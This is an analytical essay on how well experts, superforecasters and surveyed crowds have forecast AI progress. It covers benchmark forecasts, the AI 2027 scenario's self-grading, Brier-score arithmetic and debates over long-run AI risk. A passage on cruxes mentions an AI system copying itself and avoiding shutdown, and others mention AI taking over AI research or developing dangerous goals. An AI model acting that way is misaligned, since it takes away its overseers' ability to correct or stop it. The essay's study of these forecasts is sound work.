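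*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts, describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members of the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Since everyone had recorded a forecast before meeting the other side, the institute could see how little the debate changed their forecasts.

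The institute offered prizes for persuading others and for predicting their forecasts. It also promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those years.

### Equal overall, unequal on AI

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Those 38 covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Among these groups, the most and least accurate were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

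However, individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, and no evidence that it beat the trend-extending method.

These simple methods did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Questions about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, were different. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The last column is explained below.

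| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters, with odds multiplied by 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 26% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 21% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 46% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 7% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 25% |

The experts did better on all four but were still badly surprised. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, they had expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030, five years later than it did.

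A lead on four questions out of 38 has little effect on the average. If the experts had been one standard deviation better on those four and no better on the rest, their overall lead would have been only about 0.1 standard deviations. They also did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

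Specialists expected faster technical change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made the specialists more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology, although the two groups of specialists were presumably different people.

The four AI results suggest that the experts were better judges of AI, but the strength of this evidence depends on how independent the questions were. The experts' probabilities were between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the questions were independent, these ratios could be multiplied together, and the results would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But all four questions depended on the pace of AI progress. If the results count as a single surprise, the evidence is nearer to 2 or 4 to 1.

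The last column of the table shows the superforecasters' forecasts after multiplying their odds by 3.4 on every question. This makes them more optimistic about AI by the same amount throughout, without changing which results they thought more likely. Each adjusted forecast is within five percentage points of the experts' forecast. The experts may have had excellent reasons for expecting faster progress, but there is no sign in these four questions that they knew more about the individual benchmarks.

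The institute both wrote and scored the questions. Scoring a benchmark leaves little room for favouritism, but the choice of benchmarks is more of a problem because question writers tend to pick tests that AI systems still fail. Scores on such tests have plenty of room to rise, and a well-known test gives developers a target. People who expect slow progress may therefore do worse on questions about benchmarks than on questions about AI as a whole. Forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, though its writer cautioned that nobody had thoroughly checked the results.

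### A survey of people who expected fast progress

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran a survey around the start of 2025 on what would happen by the end of that year. It recruited people mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the 421 responses. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

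The survey respondents' median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly good. OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, while the survey was open, and the starting scores below include o3's results.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
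| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. The comparison with the 2022 tournament isn't quite fair, because forecasting a benchmark one year ahead is easier than forecasting it three years ahead, and these are medians of hundreds of forecasts. Still, the results show that an interested crowd can make useful forecasts about AI. The median forecasts overestimated progress on software and underestimated it on cybersecurity. Some people thought companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny.

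One of the best forecasts, for RE-Bench, was partly lucky. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks other models available at the time might have scored higher.

The same people did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

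The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category. Answering questions like these partly requires predicting how a company will choose to classify its products.

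People who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than people who expected them by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. The dates people gave for human-level machines were only loosely linked to their benchmark forecasts. Those with earlier dates tended to predict higher scores, but Epoch points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that they are a poor guide to when machines will be able to do people's jobs. Hardly anyone in the survey expected to wait beyond 2040, so we can't use the result to compare these forecasters with real sceptics.

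Respondents who gave later dates for human-level machines were about as accurate on benchmarks as the others. AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, says in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the world would "naively" seem to be on track for human-level machines in 2030, because the respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date was 2030. The same reasoning supports the later dates equally well.

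Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard. Three of his colleagues let the project publish their ranks, which were 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. Colleagues who did badly could have stayed anonymous. Ten resolved questions are also far too few to rank 413 people reliably.

Rankings also depended on when people answered. Daniel Kokotajlo, the colleague in 41st place, ranked 8th among the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced o3. The others answered after seeing the best FrontierMath score jump from 2% to 24%.

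### The authors of AI 2027 grade themselves

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. It estimates how fast each quantity moved relative to the scenario, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had a leading company's valuation rising from about $300 billion at publication to $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, so the growth took about six months instead of two, and its pace was roughly one-third.

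Their overall figure was about 65%, meaning that a year's progress in the scenario took about 18 months in reality. In July 2026 they raised it to about 75% based on preliminary analysis. Revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, with OpenAI's at about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than predicted. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

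The result depends on several choices the authors made. They averaged within categories of prediction first and then across categories. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, or a median of 84%. It is reassuring that they didn't choose either of these, since both would have made them look better.

Their forecast for coding tasks is harder to assess from outside. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their original model. But the graph they had published contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on it. The first figure is the one to use for judging their model, while the second shows how the forecast that readers saw in 2025 has held up.

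Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule. One was that coding systems would take instructions through workplace chat programs and make substantial changes on their own. They accepted this because people were letting the systems work more independently. But they didn't think many people were using chat programs to do it, so an outsider might have marked the prediction half right.

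### What the panel expected in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger record in 2025 with its LEAP panel. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month and plans to continue for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. LEAP's "expert" averages therefore include answers from many people who don't build AI systems.

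In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with events up to October 2026. He is a member of the panel, and in the table he gives his own forecasts more exactly than the group's.

| Question | Forecast | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
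| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% at the end of 2025 |

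These are large errors for forecasts made little more than a year ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. When the institute surveyed the panel in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

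But four of the five questions in the table had not reached their deadlines when Todd wrote, and checking early reveals underestimates before overestimates. A forecast that revenue will be $90 billion in December can prove too low by July, while a forecast of $225 billion can't prove too high until December. Todd made the $225 billion forecast himself, for all the leading companies, and thinks it might be too optimistic. The errors on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large to be explained by early checking, but the panel can't be fully scored until all the questions have resolved.

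Superforecasters didn't always expect the slowest progress. LEAP asked when an AI system would beat them on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the superforecasters' median answer was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described AI models as probably level with superforecasters. If AI systems pull clearly ahead before 2028, all three groups' median forecasts will have been too late, and the superforecasters' will have been the closest.

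Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, stresses that many of them expected an early AI win because of how the benchmark works. The benchmark has many questions on weather, sport and financial data, and so many systems compete that one may win by luck. These are good reasons to expect an early date, and they came from people who knew the subject well. Superforecasters may have been slow on other AI questions because they lacked such detailed knowledge.

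### Todd's ranking of the groups

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests that when leaders said something would happen in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

That allowance is generous, because something that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long as predicted. A superforecaster who predicts three years for something that takes one is off by the same factor in the other direction. Company leaders also rarely give probabilities, so their confidence is hard to judge. They see unreleased models and decide what their companies work on, which should help them forecast, but they also benefit when investors and recruits expect rapid progress. Their record may reflect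 inside knowledge or salesmanship that turned out to be nearly right, and a reader can't easily tell which.

Todd chose the comparisons and graded himself, though he is frank about his mistakes. Of the five formal forecasts he discusses, three were still within his ranges and two were much too slow. He gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. If a system is improving at a constant rate and its score rises from 2% to 4%, the next score is more likely to be 8% than 6%, and the doubling is likely to continue until the score approaches the top of the scale. A forecaster who adds two points each time will therefore be far too low after a few steps.

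The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. These forecasts look very poor, but nobody can score them until mathematicians validate the proof, which may take years.

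In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. His prediction deserves some credit because he made it publicly and others dismissed it. But many prominent people make bold predictions about AI, and we hear about the ones that come true. To judge Schmidt's skill, we would need a list of everything he predicted, drawn up by someone who didn't know the outcomes.

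Todd also rates *AI 2027* as one of the most accurate forecasts, citing an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. He adds that the scenario described its authors' most likely outcome, not their median, and the two can be years apart. Someone may think a breakthrough is more likely in 2027 than in any other single year, yet still think it will probably come later, because the later years together hold more of the probability. The authors could therefore be well calibrated even if events run behind the scenario.

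### Skill, or a leaning that suited the period?

A forecaster can get an excellent record on AI without being able to tell which outcomes are more likely than others. Suppose the questions all ask whether progress will pass some threshold, and one forecaster always answers 70% while another always answers 30%. If progress is fast and 80% of the questions resolve "yes", their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.41. If progress is slow and 20% resolve "yes", the scores swap. Although neither forecaster has any discrimination, the gap between their scores is much larger than the usual gap between good and mediocre forecasters.

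Most of the evidence in favour of forecasters who expect fast progress is of this kind. All four AI results in the 2022 tournament were surprisingly fast, so none of them counted against a person who expected everything to be fast. The climate questions did include a slow result, and the specialists' optimism made their forecasts less accurate there.

The AI Digest survey is a slightly better test of judgment because some of its results were slower than people expected. The AI Futures Project says its staff did especially well on Cybench, which rose faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly. A general belief in fast change doesn't explain both successes, though it does explain why they predicted too much progress on their worst questions, SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. The two successes are some evidence of judgment, but they come from three people who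 chose to be identified.

Forecasters who expected slower progress have a stronger case outside the benchmarks. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there haven't been any. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks have made the fast forecasts look better than they are, because benchmarks consist mostly of tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied.

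Naam's data come from two companies' accounts of their own work, and he uses little or nothing from Anthropic because it hasn't released comparable figures. AI revenue has also grown much faster than even the optimistic AI Digest respondents expected, which counts against his argument. Still, his argument shows how much forecasters' rankings depend on the choice of questions. Forecasters who expected fast progress do best on benchmark questions, but those who expected slower progress might do best on questions about GDP, jobs and messy research tasks.

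Forecasters haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones. About seven years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers and judged them "just right" overall. Language systems had advanced faster than the researchers expected, while games and robotics had gone more slowly. Assuming that experts were too cautious would not have improved on their forecasts over that period.

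Being right about the overall pace can also be a skill, probably the most valuable one for anyone concerned with transformative AI. The scores can't show whether a forecaster had this skill or guessed, but what she wrote at the time may help. In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think, and better software around them. All four have kept working so far, which supports his reasoning as well as his conclusion. He would deserve less credit if AI had beaten his forecasts because of a development he never mentioned.

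More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he does, the experts will again score better, mostly because they expected fast progress. The questions on the labour force in rich countries and on software's share of the American economy may reveal more about forecasters' skill, because employment and economic output could stay close to their old trends while AI systems keep improving. A forecaster who gets both those and the AGI question right will have shown that she can tell which parts of the world AI changes quickly.

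## Does accuracy over a few years show whose long-run view of AI to trust?

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered short-run questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025, and also estimated the risk of several kinds of catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low estimates, or mostly high ones, that would have been a reason to give their view more weight.

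For now, nobody can settle the argument about AI risk by pointing to the better forecasters, because there are good forecasters on both sides. But short-run skill could still be useful for long-run questions. The institute compared people's accuracy with their opinions about 2100, since nobody can yet measure how accurate those opinions are. Suppose the best forecasters all put some risk at 3% or 4%, while half of the worst say 0% and the other half say 7%. The correlation between accuracy and opinion would be zero, even though skill had kept the best forecasters away from both extremes.

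The test could also have missed a real link between skill and opinion, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If lasting skill accounts for 30% of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.14 (0.25 × √0.3). With 169 participants, chance can produce a correlation of that size.

The participants were also fairly similar in skill, which lowers correlations further. A correlation of 0.3 in the general population would fall to about 0.16 in a group whose skill varied half as much. Adding less skilled people would raise the correlation, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between two good forecasters.

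Opinions about the distant future are hard to measure too. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a survey that participants answered after the tournament. One question asked for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as world GDP in some year exceeding 115% of its earlier peak. Another asked for the chance of the same growth by 2100, without mentioning AI. Such growth can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, yet the median answer among AI specialists was 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. Among superforecasters, the medians were 3.8% and 3%. Answers that depend this much on wording will correlate weakly with any other measure, including short-run accuracy.

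### Forecasts that look decades ahead

Tetlock used to be pessimistic about forecasting this far ahead. In a passage from *Superforecasting* (2015) that Sempere quotes, he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky guesses. He added that the accuracy of experts' predictions in his earlier research had declined towards chance by five years out.

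Muehlhauser looked up the scores behind that last claim and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. The data also covered much shorter periods than those that matter for AI, since "long-term" usually meant three to five years. Older exercises that looked further ahead gave forecasters little incentive to be accurate. Many had no concrete plan for checking the forecasts, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises ever checked them.

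Better evidence became available once the outcomes of some of Tetlock's oldest questions were known. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The table shows average Brier scores.

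| | Always predicting no change | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores get worse with time, partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. But the forecasters' skill relative to always predicting no change did not decline steadily. The nuclear experts did no better than that simple method at five years, but their error was roughly 70% lower at ten years and nearly 60% lower at 25. On borders, both groups' error was between a third and a half lower at every forecast length.

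Experts predicted developments in nuclear weapons better than non-experts did, but they were no better at predicting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has an equally good theory of why borders move. Forecasts about AI probably involve both kinds of knowledge. How much computing power companies can build by 2035 is partly an engineering question, but whether governments would restrain a dangerous system is more like a question about borders.

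The nuclear result is the best available evidence that people who are more accurate over a few years stay more accurate over decades, but it depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasts for different time spans also overlap. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, so anyone who predicted this in 1997 earned credit for the same insight on the 5-, 10- and 25-year questions. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of candidate and time span as separate evidence, which makes the experts' lead look more certain than it is.

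### The record of past futurists

People who predicted technology decades ahead are a closer parallel to AI forecasters, although their records are harder to score. Arb Research scored old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky used this work to argue that futurists' record was "fine", which Sempere treats as spin. Sempere prefers a more thorough review by the programmer Dan Luu, who found that many futurists did badly and looked for what distinguished them from those who did well.

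Luu found that the poor predictors applied a few big ideas to every subject and knew little about the subjects themselves. They rarely examined their past errors, and some used their few correct predictions to promote their next ones. The relatively accurate predictors had deep knowledge of their subject and tended to learn from their mistakes.

One big idea on Luu's list was that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, was supremely important. He found that people who relied on such ideas generally predicted badly, whether or not the ideas were correct. A forecaster today who is right that computing power drives AI progress could fail in the same way by applying that idea to employment, war and politics without knowing much about them.

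Luu's emphasis on deep knowledge seems to conflict with Tetlock's early findings about experts. Luu explains this by saying that Tetlock mostly studied people making predictions outside their own fields. The nuclear forecasts support this explanation, but the border forecasts don't. Deep understanding is also easier to recognise in someone whose predictions have already come true, so Luu's review is better evidence about the habits of bad futurists than about how to identify a good one in advance.

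### Predicting no change wins until it fails

Sempere has a more basic objection to judging long-run views by short-run records. He imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year, where one forecaster correctly says 2% every year and another says 0%. In a year without a catastrophe, the first gets a Brier score of 0.02² = 0.0004 and the second gets a perfect 0. The correct forecaster falls slightly further behind each year until a catastrophe happens.

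| Years without a catastrophe | Chance of this if the risk is 2% a year | Total lead of the 0% forecaster | Strength of the evidence for 0% over 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 0.004 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 25 | 60% | 0.010 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 50 | 36% | 0.020 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 100 | 13% | 0.040 | 7.5 to 1 |

If the 2% view is right, the forecaster who said 0% will still be ahead after ten years 82% of the time. The last column gives the probability of a quiet spell under the 0% view, which is 1, divided by its probability under the 2% view. A quiet decade is weak evidence for the 0% view, and someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should end up only 55% confident in it.

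In the year of the catastrophe, the 2% forecaster scores 0.9604 and the 0% forecaster scores 1. The difference of 0.0396 makes up for what the 2% forecaster lost over 99 quiet years. Under the logarithmic score, the 0% forecaster would do much worse that year, scoring minus infinity, but she would still be ahead until the catastrophe happened. Under any scoring rule, a forecaster can't get credit for a warning before the event.

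Many independent questions about rare events would solve the problem. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who always says 2% beats one who always says 0% whenever more than 1% of the events happen. With a thousand independent events that each have a 2% chance, the forecaster who says 2% would score better about 99% of the time. But there are far fewer than a thousand independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe that leaves people alive to score the forecasts.

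Tetlock and colleagues also asked the 1997 forecasters for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the nuclear experts said 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the experts have the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If someone had used one in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 against 0.73.

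Nobody knows which forecasts were closer to the true risk. Even if the risk had been 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war. The experts' better record also doesn't help in choosing between the two groups' longer-run forecasts, because those converge. Experts gave a 29% chance of nuclear use within 50 years and 40% within 100, and the others gave 30% and 42%.

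### Good forecasters who disagree

Sempere also points out that the answer an organiser gets depends on which good forecasters they happen to recruit. His own group, Samotsvety, expects AI to bring rapid change, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament mostly didn't. Hadshar presents the two groups' forecasts side by side.

| Chance of AGI by | Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | Samotsvety, January 2023 |
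|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 31% |
| 2050 | 21% | 63% |
| 2100 | 75% | 81% |

Some of the gap comes from differences between the questions. The tournament asked whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, while Samotsvety forecast a system that could pass a demanding test of conversation. OpenAI also released ChatGPT between the two forecasts. But these differences don't easily explain a factor of 31. An assessor who relies on short-run records still has to choose between two groups with good ones.

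Sempere suspects that forecasters may have adapted to a period of relatively slow technological progress, much as start-ups adapted to low interest rates. Forecasters who update carefully on evidence also succeed only if the truth is among the possibilities they are considering. Most observers, including people who had spent years thinking about the dangers of AI, did not foresee the rise of large language models.

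Some views are also nearly impossible to test in the short run. In late 2021, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, held a series of discussions with people who disagreed. Sempere had hoped the discussions would lead to large bets, but they didn't. His explanation is that someone can be confident that a powerful AI will eventually turn on humanity without having strong views about the next few years.

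### Why skill might carry over anyway

Tetlock and colleagues reply that giving no weight to a good record is an extreme position. It requires certainty that an abrupt break has made everything learned from the past useless, and people with that kind of certainty tend to be poor forecasters.

Some short-run habits ought to be useful at any distance. A forecaster who has learned that only 70% of her "90%" predictions come true has a good reason to be less confident about 2100. Long-run estimates also need careful arithmetic. If the chance of a disaster is 1% in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *T* years is

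$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.01)^T$$

which comes to 63% over a century. Someone who adds up the yearly chances gets 100%, and someone who averages them gets 1%. In the study of nuclear weapons and borders, most people raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer, and the nuclear experts came closest to the formula. They also had the most accurate forecasts, though with so few events this could be a coincidence.

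This argument works best for gradual changes. Tetlock and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that top forecasters are so well adapted to ordinary events that they would fail to foresee a rare, enormous one. Transformative AI would be such an event. A good short-run record is therefore a reason to expect fewer careless mistakes in a long-run forecast, but only a weak reason to prefer a forecast of slow change to one of upheaval.

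Tetlock and colleagues want both camps to commit to predictions before the next study, so that neither can explain away every new result. A sceptic might predict that experts will have no advantage beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, while a more hopeful researcher might predict an advantage of 0.2, give or take 0.15. The nuclear experts' advantage was 0.4, which differs from the sceptic's prediction by four times her margin, but from the hopeful researcher's by only 1.3 times his. The border experts had no advantage, which fits the sceptic's prediction better.

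### Eight weeks of searching for a decisive question

If the two sides in the AI debate disagree about the next few years, events could soon show which side understands AI better. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such disagreements in an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

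Eleven participants were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were specialists worried about AI risk. They had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

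The participants read, argued online and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. For some participants, the discussions had little to do with that fall. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received from politicians and the public since GPT-4's release.

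The two groups also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best cruxes due to resolve by 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

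Several cruxes together might be more informative, but the researchers did not ask how the answers would be related. If METR found one dangerous ability, it would probably find others, so a second finding would add less information than the first.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the sceptics didn't expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the worried group expected this in 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable, and the worried group gave 40%.

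This makes a good record on AI benchmarks less relevant to the argument about risk than it might seem. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities both turned out to be weak cruxes. Correctly predicting every benchmark score would show that a forecaster understood the pace of progress, but the two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

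The groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so sudden extinction was unlikely. The worried participants reasoned that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Either comparison could lead to accurate forecasts for 2030 and still be wrong for 2100.

### What the questions for 2030 could add

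When the tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute can check whether people who were accurate up to 2025 were also accurate over eight years. This will be a better test of whether skill carries over than the current one, which compares people's accuracy with their opinions.

A positive result could still mislead if some forecasters did well in both periods only because they tend to expect fast progress. The institute could guard against this by repeating the analysis on questions that depend less on the pace of AI, such as global temperatures and the number of international health emergencies. If the same people are also the most accurate on those questions, skill is a more likely explanation.

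One of the tournament's AI questions could produce a large surprise. It asked when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour conversation test with hostile questioners, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster said 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120, and the median AI specialist said 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2100. If such a system appears before 2030, the date will be well outside the superforecasters' range and, unless it is 2029, outside the specialists' range too.

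Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe will provide almost no evidence about which group is right. If the worried group's 20% risk were spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, about two percentage points of it would fall before 2030, so the likelihood ratio would favour the sceptics by only 1.02 to 1.

The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much people should trust whichever side turns out to be right about AI in 2030. A combined estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 depends heavily on how much weight each side gets. Giving them equal weight, by taking the geometric mean of their odds, produces an estimate of 1.7%. Giving the sceptics twice as much weight as the worried group lowers this to 0.7%, and doing the reverse raises it to 4%.

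## How well do crowds rank forecasts and forecasters?

One way to decide whose forecasts of AI deserve the most weight is to ask a large group of people. Crowds have helped to find good forecasters in political tournaments, where outcomes arrived within months and corrected the ranking. They have done much worse when they could judge forecasters only by reputation. If most people make the same mistake, ranking forecasters by their agreement with the crowd can also put the most accurate ones near the bottom.

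### Turning opinions into a ranking

The simplest method is to have each reader vote for one forecast, but similar forecasts can split the vote. Suppose 100 readers choose among one forecast of slow AI progress and two nearly identical forecasts of fast progress. If 40 choose the slow forecast, 35 choose one fast forecast and 25 the other, the slow forecast wins even though 60 readers preferred a fast one.

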